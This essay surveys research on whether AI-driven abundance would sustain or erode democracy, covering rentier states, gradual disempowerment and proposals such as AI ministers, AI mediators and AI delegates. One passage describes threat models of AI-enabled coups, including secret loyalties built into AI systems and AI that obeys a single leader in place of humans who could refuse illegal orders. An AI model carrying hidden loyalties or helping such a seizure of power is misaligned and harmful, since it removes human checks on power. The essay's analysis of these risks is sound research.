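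This is good news for countries that are already rich and democratic, but the zero in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if every year were an independent test, a true risk of 0.2% a year would produce no failures in 619 years 29% of the time, and it would give a country about an 18% chance of losing its democracy within a century. The research project Varieties of Democracy stopped classing Hungary as a democracy in 2020, although its income had risen above the table's top threshold. Przeworski and Limongi also left out six countries that got at least half of their income from oil, and those countries most resemble a state living off AI.

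*Income and Democracy* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2007) raised a more basic doubt about the link between income and democracy. As with income and civil war, differences between countries' histories could explain it. The researchers therefore asked whether each country became more democratic, relative to its own past, as it became richer. The countries that grew fastest made no more progress towards democracy than the others, either between 1970 and 1995 or between 1900 and 2000. Changes in income that politics was unlikely to have caused, such as those that followed changes in the incomes of a country's trading partners, also had no effect on democracy.

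Over 500 years, countries that grew richer also tended to become more democratic. One explanation is that countries took different paths at turning points such as colonisation, and some of these paths led to both wealth and democracy. If this is right, a sudden gift of wealth from AI would not make a country more democratic.

Other researchers have found support for part of the theory. Boix and Stokes extended the data back to the mid-nineteenth century and found that, before the Second World War, development made dictatorships more likely to become democracies. *Democracy, Development and the International System* likewise argues that development both causes and stabilises democracy, but only under certain conditions, which depend partly on which great powers dominate the world. Daniel Treisman found in *Income, Democracy, and Leader Turnover* (2015) that a rich dictatorship tends to democratise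 only after its leader has left office, so comparisons over a few years can miss the effect.

How development had this effect matters for AI. In the usual story, as Przeworski and Limongi retell it, an economy becomes too complex to run by command. Employers need the active cooperation of workers who know things their bosses don't, and these workers organise and push the regime out. The effect Boix and Stokes found was strongest in the age of factories, when rulers were coming to depend on more people. Advanced AI could raise incomes while reducing that dependence, in which case past growth would be a poor guide.

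### When rulers need their people

The pessimists' argument is also older than AI. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), the historian Charles Tilly traced many political rights to war. European rulers needed money and soldiers to fight, but their subjects could hide their wealth, desert or rebel. So rulers often bargained, granting parliaments, courts and eventually social benefits in return for taxes and service.

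Mass armies made ordinary men more valuable to the state. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, and to those aged 19 or over who had served in the war. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was conscripting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage argue that railways made armies of millions possible by moving and feeding them, and that long-range, accurate weapons later made such armies less useful. So technology has already reduced the need for soldiers once, and the democracies that stopped conscripting did not take back the vote.

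Being needed doesn't guarantee rights, however, because people gain bargaining power only if they can withhold what the ruler needs. Tsarist Russia conscripted huge numbers of peasants without giving them a say in government, and North Korea does much the same today.

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues made this idea more precise in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). Every leader depends on a "winning coalition", the supporters who keep the leader in office. In a dictatorship it may consist of a few generals and officials, while in a democracy it includes a large share of the voters. Leaders can reward their coalition with private favours or with public services that benefit everyone, and the size of the coalition determines which secures its loyalty for less money.

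Suppose a ruler can spend 1000 either on public services, which would give everyone in the country a benefit of 2, or on favours split equally among his key supporters. The supporters gain more from favours if there are fewer than 500 of them. A ruler who needs 5000 soldiers and officials could give each only 0.2 in favours, so he builds roads and clinics. If machines replace all but 50 of them, he can give each of the rest 20, so he spends the money on favours instead.

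Suppose the country becomes a thousand times richer, and both the budget and the value of the services it buys grow a thousandfold. The threshold is still 500. In this model, abundance doesn't change whom the ruler serves, but automation does, because it changes how many people he needs.

Abundance would make it easier for a ruler to be generous, though. If his budget grew a thousandfold, he could spend just 1% of it on the public and still be spending ten times the whole of the old budget. His people might live very well but have no way to stop him if he decided to end that spending.

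### What oil has done to politics

Some governments already have plenty of money without needing much tax or labour from their people. Hossein Mahdavy described Iran as a "rentier state" of this kind in 1970, and later writers summed up the politics of such states by reversing the American Revolution's slogan to "no representation without taxation". These governments can use the money to buy off opposition, as Colgan's revolutionary governments can.

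Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that oil makes dictatorships last longer. Between 1960 and 2008, no dictatorship with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico successfully became a democracy. He cites an analysis that pooled 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil had a clear negative effect on democracy. The evidence on existing democracies is mixed. Some studies find that oil makes them more stable, some find no effect, and some find that it helps only rich ones with strong institutions.

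In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) disagreed. Like Acemoglu and colleagues, they compared each country with its own past, using data from 1800 to 2006. They found that of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, eight had become less democratic as their resource income rose, while 19 had become more democratic.

In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and found that both sides were partly right. Until the 1970s, oil made little difference to democracy. From about 1980, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers, and at five times the rate of the larger producers. Haber and Menaldo had missed this partly because they looked only at countries with resources. Many of those became more democratic, but countries without oil changed much more.

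Andersen and Ross think the date is explained by who received the money. A few foreign companies took most of the profit from oil until governments nationalised the industry. They cite an estimate that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% in 1974. This matters for AI, because by the same reasoning, a country could host a very profitable AI industry without becoming a rentier state, provided that its government still lived mainly on other taxes. (The owners of the industry might then have too much influence over the government, which is a different problem.)

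The effect of oil was also modest. Andersen and Ross estimate that since the mid-1980s oil has accounted for about 3% of the variation in democracy scores within oil-producing countries, or about 4.5% if it affects only dictatorships. Smith and Waldner go further in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, arguing that the curse is almost entirely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. The small monarchies there are unusual in having survived as separate states, and the general pattern disappears once Smith and Waldner correct for this. Mexico and Indonesia became democracies despite their oil.

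Oil money seems to have helped some dictators keep power, but it hasn't reliably destroyed democracies. The pessimists' argument about AI therefore depends on AI affecting democracies differently than oil did.

### A state that runs without people

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that abundance would make governments answer to their people less. They expect governments and companies that earn their income from AI to lose their reasons to invest in people, because schools and clinics would no longer produce more valuable workers. An oil state still needs engineers, clerks and soldiers, and has a reason to develop other industries because the oil will run out. AI could replace those workers and would not run out.

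Drago and Laine compare two countries that received similar resource income, a little over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept most of the money. Neither country was a democracy, so a rentier state can be generous without being accountable. Drago and Laine cite research that attributes Gulf rulers' generosity to fear of revolt, and they doubt that rulers with AI surveillance and armed drones would have much to fear.

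Drago and Laine also expect competition between states to discourage generosity, and they cite ancient warfare as a precedent. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite with bronze weapons and chariots could dominate everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many ordinary men, and power spread more widely. If AI makes small elites militarily strong again, a state that spends heavily on its citizens might fall behind one that doesn't. This argument seems weaker if abundance is extreme, since a decent life for everyone might then cost a tiny share of the budget.

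It is also unclear that AI would produce profits like those from oil. Companies can build rival AI systems and undercut one another, whereas nobody can create another Saudi oilfield. If AI became cheap, much of the benefit would go to its users. The profits might then go to the owners of land, energy and chips, and a government could fund itself from those profits just as easily.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a slower process that could happen without a greedy ruler. Each ministry, court and police force adopts AI because it is cheaper or better, and because rival states are doing the same. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI to advise them, draft their laws and explain what existing laws mean. Services may improve and crime may fall, but the state needs its citizens' taxes less, and there are fewer officials and soldiers who could refuse a bad order.

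Kulveit and colleagues object to an obvious remedy, having the state tax AI and share out the money. People would then have an income but would depend on the state for it, whereas today the state depends on them for taxes. They conclude that redistribution would solve the economic problem by making the political one more dangerous. That is a reason to make the payments hard for a government to stop. It doesn't seem a good reason to oppose redistribution, since people with neither wages nor benefits would have even less power.

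*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. But people who noticed they were losing influence could vote to slow the process down. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that improving services could hide the change until voting no longer made much difference.

A sudden seizure of power would be easier to notice but might leave no time to respond. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar share Amodei's worry that AI will replace the people who might refuse an illegal order. In December 2024 South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many of the soldiers held back, and enough legislators got inside to vote the order down within hours. Going by Przeworski and Limongi's figures, a democracy as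 rich as South Korea should be safe, but it survived partly because its soldiers could hesitate.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could remove this protection. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys him personally. Someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems, and these loyalties might spread to the military systems those AIs help build. Or a few people, perhaps at an AI company, could have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and weapons design. To prevent this, the three researchers want developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups, outside experts to check for hidden loyalties, and several institutions to share access to the most capable systems.

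### Acting while voters still have power

Most of these dangers are in the future, and citizens of democracies can still vote, strike and refuse to serve. They could use that power, while they have it, to set binding limits on the state. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power may be possible only if people make them before AI transforms the economy, and suggests spreading data centres and chip production across several democracies.

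People have turned temporary power into lasting power before. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that nineteenth-century elites gave poor people the vote, rather than just giving them money, because the threat of revolution comes and goes. A government that promises money in a crisis can break its promise once the threat has passed, but it can't so easily take back the vote.

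But governments still needed their voters as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and the crowds could always come back. A state that no longer needed anyone might find it easier to ignore a constitution. Legal limits would be more secure if carrying out an illegal order still required many people's cooperation, or if AI systems refused to carry it out.

Norway is the usual example of a country that managed this. When it found oil in the late 1960s, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with honest officials and working courts. Its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine cite a study which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is the best evidence for the optimists, because today's rich democracies, like Norway then, have good institutions in place before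 the money arrives.

Norway shows that a democracy can survive when the state has a large income independent of its people, but the Norwegian state still needs its people. Oil provides about 30% of its revenue, and most of the rest depends on people's work and spending. Norwegians also staff the ministries, the police and the army. We therefore can't infer from Norway what would happen if machines also did the governing and the fighting.

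AI might also help citizens organise. Amodei imagines everyone carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, who helped bring down Serbia's leader Slobodan Milošević in 2000. Dictators survive partly because people who hate them don't know how many others feel the same way, and an assistant that the government couldn't block might help people find out and plan together.

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), by Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth, found that 53% of major non-violent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 achieved their aims, compared with 26% of violent ones. The successful non-violent campaigns worked largely by persuading soldiers, officials and workers to stop cooperating with the regime. If the regime could run without these people, even a much larger protest might achieve less. Better organisation is therefore most useful before a government has automated its security forces.

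### Evidence that would separate the two predictions

For most of the past two centuries, people became richer while their rulers came to need them more, so it's hard to tell which of the two brought democracy. The predictions differ when a country becomes richer and its government needs its people less, as in Gulf monarchies such as Qatar. Their citizens are rich, healthy and educated but can't vote their rulers out. That favours the pessimists, although these countries are few, similar to one another and weren't democracies before they became rich.

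An established democracy that came to get most of its income from AI would be a better test. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022 corporate taxes made up 11.5% of average revenue in the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. They would take a shift towards the Saudi pattern as a sign that the curse had begun. But Norway has moved some way in that direction without becoming less democratic, so the source of a government's money doesn't by itself determine whether it answers to its people. It also matters how many people a government needs to enforce its orders, and whether those people can refuse.

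The optimists would have a strong case if governments that relied on AI revenue, and had automated most of their police and armed forces, still left office after losing elections and obeyed courts that ruled against them. The pessimists would have a strong case if such governments did these things less often than equally rich governments that still relied on taxing wages and on human soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue even as they lose influence, so researchers would also need to check whether policy still changed when voters changed their minds, especially when the change went against the interests of whoever controlled the AI.

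## What new forms of government have been proposed, and how would they work?

Hassabis left open what might replace democracy, but others have made more specific proposals, and five come up often. AI could run the administration, help citizens deliberate, or vote on each citizen's behalf. Betting markets could choose policies, or computers could plan the economy.

Some of these proposals are tools for existing governments, which would leave final decisions with the same people, answering to the same voters. Others would create new regimes by moving final decisions elsewhere. The same software can do either, depending on whether anyone has to obey its output.

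| Proposal | Who makes the final decision | What AI adds | Does it need abundance? | Where people have tried it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administration by AI | Ministers and officials, so far | Speed and consistency | No | Albania, United Arab Emirates |
| AI-assisted deliberation | Parliament, on citizens' advice | Drafts that many people can accept | No | Experiments in the UK |
| AI delegates | Citizens, through software | Time to vote on every question | No | Experiments and a small website |
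| Futarchy | Voters set the goal, traders pick the policy | Cheap forecasts | No | Online organisations |
| Planning by machine | Whoever sets the plan's goals | Calculation and data | Not strictly, but it makes mistakes cheaper | Soviet Union and Chile, with little computing |

A country could try the first four without waiting for abundance, and they could fail even if abundance arrived.

### An AI minister

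In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named a chatbot called Diella minister for public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. A state agency had built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026). Rama promised tenders free of corruption. The idea was that software has no relatives to favour and would judge every bid by the same criteria.

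In 2026 this was still a plan. In a speech published by the government's Media and Information Agency as *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama presented a new procurement system. He said that work on it was about to start and that Diella was being prepared to help at every stage, from technical specifications to the evaluation of bids. According to the government's summary, humans will still make the decisions. The most concrete use he described was a helpful but mostly clerical task, compiling a virtual file on each company from more than 40 public registers so that firms no longer have to collect documents before they bid.

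ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that the agency that built Diella is under investigation for allegedly rigging tenders. Whatever the investigators find, the case points to the main weakness of the idea, which is that people can rig what goes into the software without corrupting the software itself. Bidders can agree beforehand who will win, or an official can write a specification that only one firm can meet.

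Supporters can answer that AI could spot such patterns across thousands of tenders, more than any human auditor has time to read. It would still need independent people to run it and prosecutors to act on what it found. Much can probably be done without AI, judging by Rama's own figures. He said that the share of procurement procedures involving direct negotiation without a public notice fell from 31% in 2012 to 2.4% in the most recent full year, and Diella was not running procurement in any of those years.

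In April 2025, the United Arab Emirates' cabinet approved an office that would use AI to help draft and update laws. The government also wants to move half of its operations, services and tasks to AI agents within two years, according to Webindia123's *UAE advances integration of agentic AI across Federal Government* (2026). The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026) reports that 17 partners had joined the effort by late November 2026.

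Al Amir explains in *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities* that a federal decree-law the UAE cabinet issued in late 2026 allows AI to analyse and recommend but not to exercise discretionary powers. Officials must tell people when AI played a substantive part in a decision with legal consequences, and people keep their right to challenge the decision.

Both governments have formally kept the final decision in human hands. But an official who approves 500 recommendations in an eight-hour day spends less than a minute on each, which is too little time to consider it properly. The Emirati law requires closer oversight where the risks are greater, so officials could approve parking permits quickly and spend more time on deportations. Even if that works, residents may get better services without gaining any power over the government.

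### A machine that looks for common ground

Citizens' assemblies bring together a representative group of the public to discuss a difficult question and recommend an answer. They are expensive, slow and small. Researchers at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, to make this kind of discussion cheaper. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of it with 5,734 people in the UK.

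In a typical round, about five people each write a private paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements. Another uses each person's paragraph to predict how that person would rank the drafts. The system then counts these predicted rankings as votes. If one draft would beat every other draft head to head, the counting method always picks it. The participants then rank the best drafts themselves and criticise the winner, and the system writes a revised version. The round takes about 15 minutes.

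For comparison, the researchers trained one member of each of 75 groups to act as mediator and offered a bonus for popular statements. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateur mediators. Groups that used the machine also moved closer to agreement, as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question grew by about eight percentage points. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions came no closer to agreement.

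Opinions also converged when a human mediator had written the better statement, so the benefit may come from mediation in general. AI's advantage is speed, since it writes a statement in seconds. It could in principle handle hundreds of people at once, although the experiments had no more than five people per group.

The machine's statements reflected minority views as well as the majority's. Minorities made up 29% of groups on average, and their views had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% after the criticisms.

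The researchers also held an online assembly of 200 people representative of the UK population. It met for an hour a week for three weeks and discussed nine questions. Agreement that the UK should make it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change. The assembly heard no experts, and the machine doesn't check facts, so a group that starts out misinformed could agree on something false.

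Getting people to take part in deliberations run by AI may be harder than getting them to agree. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would run it, especially if they already distrusted AI. If sceptics don't take part, the assembly no longer represents the public, even if the AI treats participants fairly.

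Participants could also cheat by wording their opinions to manipulate the AI, for example to make it play up one view or leave out another. Gudiño-Rosero (2026) simulated this in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, and he proposes screening for such text and training the model to resist it.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a deeper objection from Volpe, who argues that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with real deliberation, and that Habermas himself did not think discussion should be steered towards consensus. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues reply that a group statement can set out a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because it is fair to all sides. This is a good answer if the statement is a starting point for further debate, but it is less convincing if a government presents the statement as what the public wants.

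Someone also has to choose the Habermas Machine's counting rule. In a later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out that designers could change this rule to give minorities a stronger voice. People can inspect the rule, unlike a human mediator's instincts. But whoever sets it has some of the power of someone who writes election law, so the machine is safest as a tool for advising a parliament that can ignore it.

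### A delegate for every citizen

A voter who likes one party's tax policy and another's climate policy has to give up one of them. In 2018, César Hidalgo, a researcher on collective decision-making, proposed a way around this that he calls augmented democracy. Each citizen would have a software delegate that learns their views and votes separately on every proposal, which almost nobody has the time to do themselves. The delegates could simply inform a parliament, as a detailed opinion poll would, or their votes could make law, which would be a new form of government with little need for elected representatives.

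This depends on how well the delegates predict what people want. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, used data on 267 Brazilians who had chosen between pairs of policies from the two main candidates' programmes in 2022. They trained six language models on the choices of half of these people and had the models predict the others' choices from details such as age, education and political leaning. The best model was right 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. All six were less accurate for conservatives than for liberals, and for people without a college education than for those with one.

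These models are now old. Joon Sung Park and colleagues had more success in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024) by basing each simulated person on a two-hour interview with a real person. The simulations predicted people's survey answers 85% as accurately as those people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. That is impressive, though answering a survey is easier than judging a new bill.

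Errors that favor one side can change the result of a vote. Suppose 52% of citizens support a law, and delegates vote as the citizens they represent would 77% of the time. If the delegates are equally accurate for both sides, 51% of them vote for the law and it passes. If they are right for 74% of supporters and 80% of opponents, their average accuracy is still 77%, but only 48% vote for the law and it fails.

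*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where such delegates have taken part in 140 deliberations. A delegate interviews its user, keeps notes, and can then join discussions while the user is away. Opinions that delegates wrote from their notes alone were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same phrase. Longer notes did not make the opinions more distinctive.

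Most likely, the language model fills the gaps with its own tendencies, which may not be stable. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) had nine models vote on 48 Swiss federal proposals. The models' political positions depended on the kind of test and, for some models, on the language of the question. A poorly informed delegate might therefore vote differently for two like-minded citizens if one speaks French and the other German.

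Hidalgo's supporters can answer that citizens would be able to check and correct their delegates, as Habermolt's users can. But of the 91 users whose delegates had submitted opinions through the site's own system, only eight had ever revised one. Delegates could ask their users before voting on anything important, which would make the votes more faithful but bring back some of the work the delegates were meant to save. People also sometimes change their minds when they have to argue with someone, and better prediction can't make up for losing that. Low and colleagues note that with AI delegates, most of the arguing happens while the citizen is absent.

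### Voting on goals, betting on policies

The economist Robin Hanson set out a system called futarchy in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2013). Voters, through their representatives, would define a measure of national welfare. Traders in betting markets would then bet on whether each proposed policy would raise it, and the government would adopt the policies that market prices indicated would do so.

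Suppose the measure is an index from 0 to 100 that combines income, health and leisure, and parliament is considering a new railway. In one market, people trade a contract that pays $1 for every point on the index in ten years if the railway is built. In a second market, they trade the same contract for the case where it isn't. If the prices settle at $62 and $58, traders expect the railway to add four points, so the government builds it. Traders in the second market get their money back, because nobody will learn what the index would have been without the railway. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) describes the same rule for the market on a rejected policy, which has to close.

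A trader who is confident that the index will reach 66 with the railway can buy at $62 and expect to make $4. Traders therefore profit by acting on what they know and lose money when they are wrong, whereas politicians can be wrong for decades without any personal penalty.

These prices can mislead because they predict what will happen *if* a policy is adopted, which can differ greatly from what the policy *causes*. Suppose a government wants to build a grand monument, which would lower the index by three points. The economy is equally likely to turn out strong or weak. Without the monument, the index would reach 70 in a strong economy and 50 in a weak one. The government makes the final decision and knows more about the economy than traders do. It builds the monument 90% of the time when the economy is strong and 10% of the time when it is weak.

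| | Index if built | Index if not built |
|---|---|---|
| Strong economy | 67 | 70 |
| Weak economy | 47 | 50 |
| Average, given the government's choice | 65 | 52 |

Traders who understood this would price the contracts at $65 and $52. A harmful monument would then appear to produce a gain of 13 points, because it is more likely to be built in good times.

Hanson has answered that the distortion shrinks if decision-makers know nothing that traders don't, and that a government could decide a small share of proposals by lottery. If only bets on those proposals counted, prices would reflect the policies' effects, because the lottery's outcome doesn't depend on the state of the economy. But the government would sometimes have to adopt policies that traders expect to do harm. People might tolerate this for bus timetables, but few would accept it for a decision to go to war.

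Random choice also helps discourage dishonest trading. Suppose the government always picks the option with the highest price. Option A trades at 60 and option B at 55, but one trader knows that A would yield only 20. If she sells A until its price falls to 20, the government picks B, her bets on A are cancelled and she earns nothing. If she stops selling at 56, the government picks A and she makes about $38 on each contract, but the country gets 20 points instead of 55. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a proof that some decision markets can be manipulated this way, and *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains how choosing partly at random can restore the incentive to be honest.

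No country has tried futarchy, but MetaDAO, an online organisation that manages cryptocurrency funds, has used it since 2023, with the price of its own token as the measure of success. AI could make futarchy more practical for governments by trading in thousands of markets too small to interest human experts. Futarchy doesn't require abundance, and abundance might even make it harder to run, because people would have little reason to bet if money stopped mattering, as Musk predicts.

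A parliament could consult the market prices and still make its own decisions. If the prices were binding, elected politicians would control only the definition of welfare. That definition would be fiercely contested because it would have to state how much income a year of life is worth.

### Planning without markets

Hanson wants markets to choose policies. Socialist economists once hoped to replace markets altogether, and AI has revived the question of whether a computer could allocate resources in place of prices.

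The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises began the dispute in 1920. An engineer can calculate how much steel or how much aluminium a bridge would take, but she can't tell from engineering alone which metal other people need more urgently. Market prices give her a rough answer. Mises argued that a state which owned every mine and factory would have no such prices, and so could not distinguish careful use from waste.

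Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, replied in 1936 that planners could find the right prices by trial and error. They would raise a price when goods ran short and lower it when goods piled up, and managers of state firms would treat these prices as given. In an essay published in 1967, after his death, he argued that a computer could now solve the equations in less than a second.

The mathematics partly supports Lange. In 1939 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed a method for finding the best plan with limited resources. The method also yields a "shadow price" for each resource, which measures how much better the plan would be with one more unit of it. A planning computer would therefore calculate its own prices, but their accuracy would depend on its data.

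Friedrich Hayek's central point in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) was that much of the knowledge an economy depends on is local and short-lived. A foreman may sense that a machine is about to fail, or a shopkeeper may guess that customers would accept a substitute. Few people write such things down, and some would rather hide them. A Soviet factory manager who reported his true capacity could expect a higher target the next year, so managers routinely reported less.

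AI weakens part of Hayek's argument. Sensors can detect a failing machine, and an AI assistant could question the shopkeeper. It is harder to find out how much people want something when they give up nothing by asking for it. Planners could give every household an equal budget of points to spend, but the points would soon work like money, and the points needed to buy each good would be its price. Lange accepted this, and his scheme let consumers choose what to buy.

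History offers only weak evidence on how well modern computing could plan an economy. The Soviet Union planned its economy mostly on paper and never built the national computer network that the cybernetics pioneer Viktor Glushkov proposed. In Chile, Salvador Allende's government linked state factories by telex to a single computer between 1971 and 1973. The network helped the government move supplies during a truck owners' strike, but a coup ended the project before it could manage an economy. Large companies such as Walmart plan enormous flows of goods internally, but they can look up outside prices for almost everything.

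This is the only proposal that abundance would clearly help. If steel cost almost nothing, building the bridge from the wrong metal would waste little. Planners would still have to ration land and whatever else stayed scarce, which would give them a great deal of power. In a fully planned economy, an opposition party would depend on the planners for its offices and computers. Voters could set the plan's goals, but they might struggle to remove a government that controlled everything its rivals needed.

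### If there is plenty, why have a state?

Friedrich Engels thought that planning would eventually make government unnecessary. In *Anti-Dühring* (1878) he argued that the state exists to let one class hold down another, and that classes exist because societies have never produced enough for everyone. Once industry produced plenty and society owned it in common, the state would have nobody left to hold down and wither away. He wrote that "the government of persons is replaced by the administration of things". His idea is the closest in this section to the claim that abundance will transform government.

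The philosopher David Hume had reached a similar conclusion about justice more than a century earlier. In 1751 he wrote that if nature had supplied everything anyone could want, nobody would have thought of dividing goods into mine and yours. Hume was imagining a world without scarcity, which advanced AI would not create.

Suppose a thousand rich families want the hundred houses on a particular beach. An auction, a lottery or a waiting list could allocate the houses, but people would disagree about which was fair, and some of the losers might refuse to leave. When people want the same thing, administering things involves governing people. Machines could run the lottery and even hear the appeals, but someone would have to enforce their rulings.

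Safety also needs a judge. Lenin, who took up Engels's idea in *The State and Revolution* (1917), expected ordinary people to deal with the occasional troublemaker as readily as a crowd breaks up a scuffle. But a crowd can't tell whether a neighbour with a home laboratory and a capable AI is making a vaccine or a virus. Policing such laboratories takes inspectors with a right to enter, rules of evidence to protect the innocent, and a court that can shut a laboratory down. Abundance would put these laboratories within reach of far more people, so this part of the state might have to grow.

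## Why is it hard to test these forecasts before the event?

Engels's 1878 forecast that the state would wither away is still hard to disprove. The Soviet state lasted about seventy years without doing so, but his defenders can answer that it never met his condition of producing plenty for everyone. Defenders of AI forecasts can likewise say that the conditions were never met, and these forecasts are hard to disprove for several other reasons.

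### Vague terms and missing dates

Hassabis expects radical abundance to begin in 2030, but he hasn't said how much energy, water or income per person would count. Musk is clearer about the date, suggesting in The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026) that we see "where we stand in 2036". He says the most likely outcome is an age when "anyone can have anything they can think of", but that standard could never be fully met because people can always think of something they can't have, such as a house on a beach that is already full.

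Musk's other remarks imply different thresholds. In a March 2026 interview on Moonshots with Peter Diamandis (*Elon Musk*, 2026), he forecast that the economy would grow tenfold within ten years. He also said that satisfying every want people can think of would probably take an economy a thousand times larger than today's. Diamandis's newsletter, *From Hyperabundance to Terafab* (2026), quotes the thousandfold figure as an upper benchmark for what Diamandis calls "Hyperabundance". If the economy is ten times larger in 2036, it will match Musk's forecast but still be a hundredth of the size he said would probably satisfy every want.

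### Conditions that excuse failure

The forecasts all depend on AI that doesn't exist yet, but that alone doesn't have to make them untestable. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that the forecasting site Metaculus has a question on when the first "general AI" will appear, which it defines by a set of tests. One test requires the AI to pass as human for two hours while people who can send it text, images and audio try to expose it. If a system passes all the tests and the predicted abundance doesn't follow, nobody can explain this by saying that kind of AI doesn't exist yet, although they could still say that robots and power stations take time to build.

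Other conditions already include the predicted result. Hassabis forecasts abundance "if everything goes well". Musk predicted it "in the benign scenario of the future" at Davos in January 2026, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. If the next decade ends in war or mass poverty, neither forecast will have failed, because neither condition will have been met.

Khosla's condition that politics must permit abundance is useful in testing his forecast only if people can tell whether it has been met without looking at the result. They could do so if he listed the political obstacles beforehand, such as a ban on robot labour. If he named them only after abundance had failed to arrive, he could always find one to explain the failure.

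### One world

Dube and Vargas could compare Colombia's coffee districts with its oil districts, but researchers have no world without AI to compare with this one. In a passage that the website Farnam Street quotes, the philosopher Karl Popper argues that we can't test a universal hypothesis by observing "one unique process". Someone who watches a single caterpillar, however carefully, won't learn from it that it will become a butterfly. If wars became rare after 2036, AI might be the cause, but so might nuclear weapons, ageing populations or luck.

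Countries would probably become abundant at different times, so researchers could make some comparisons between them. But a war involves at least two countries, and one country's wealth affects its neighbours. If a poor state attacked because it feared a neighbour's AI, researchers making a simple comparison would count the war as one started by a country without abundance, which would make abundance look peaceful.

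Forecasts given as probabilities are even harder to prove wrong. In March, Musk put the chance that the future will be "great" at about 80%. Only one future will happen, and his figure is compatible with that future being great or not.

### When abundance depends on peace

Musk called his forecast that the economy would grow tenfold in ten years "a fairly comfortable prediction", but added that World War III could "put a kink in those plans". He then repeated the forecast "in the absence of World War 3", and made the same exception when he spoke to The Economist in July. Such growth would average about 26% a year, faster than even Amodei has suggested, and a world war would probably prevent it.

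Musk's forecast of abundance depends on peace. This is a problem for anyone who uses it to argue that AI will bring peace, though not for Musk, who was only forecasting abundance. The argument isn't necessarily circular, since peace in the 2030s could create abundance that prevents wars in the 2050s. But it gives no reason to expect peace in the 2030s, when a race for advanced AI might be most dangerous.

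War could also make the evidence misleading by preventing abundance. Imagine 100 worlds in which abundance has no effect on war. A world war breaks out in 10 of them and prevents abundance there. Of the 90 peaceful worlds, 63 become abundant and 27 don't. None of the 63 abundant worlds has had a world war, compared with 10 of the other 37, or 27%. Someone comparing the two groups might wrongly conclude that abundance prevents war. Counting only the wars that start after abundance arrives would avoid this mistake, but would leave out the dangerous years beforehand.

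### Forecasts that change behaviour

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler argues for peace on the condition that leaders understand the prospects "in advance", so belief in the forecast is part of what would produce the peace. Leaders who believed it might hold back from war years before any growth, even if the growth never came. If leaders didn't believe it and went to war, the war would not refute Drexler, because his condition would not have been met. A fair test would require knowing what leaders privately expected.

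The belief that AI will bring abundance could also cause a war, if it convinced one state that its rival was about to pull far ahead. The same forecast might therefore help or hinder peace, depending on how states react to it.

Warnings can also change behaviour. Suppose Drago and Laine's warning alarms voters, who stop their government from automating the police. If democracy then survives, the forecast will look wrong even though the warning worked.

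### Beyond past experience

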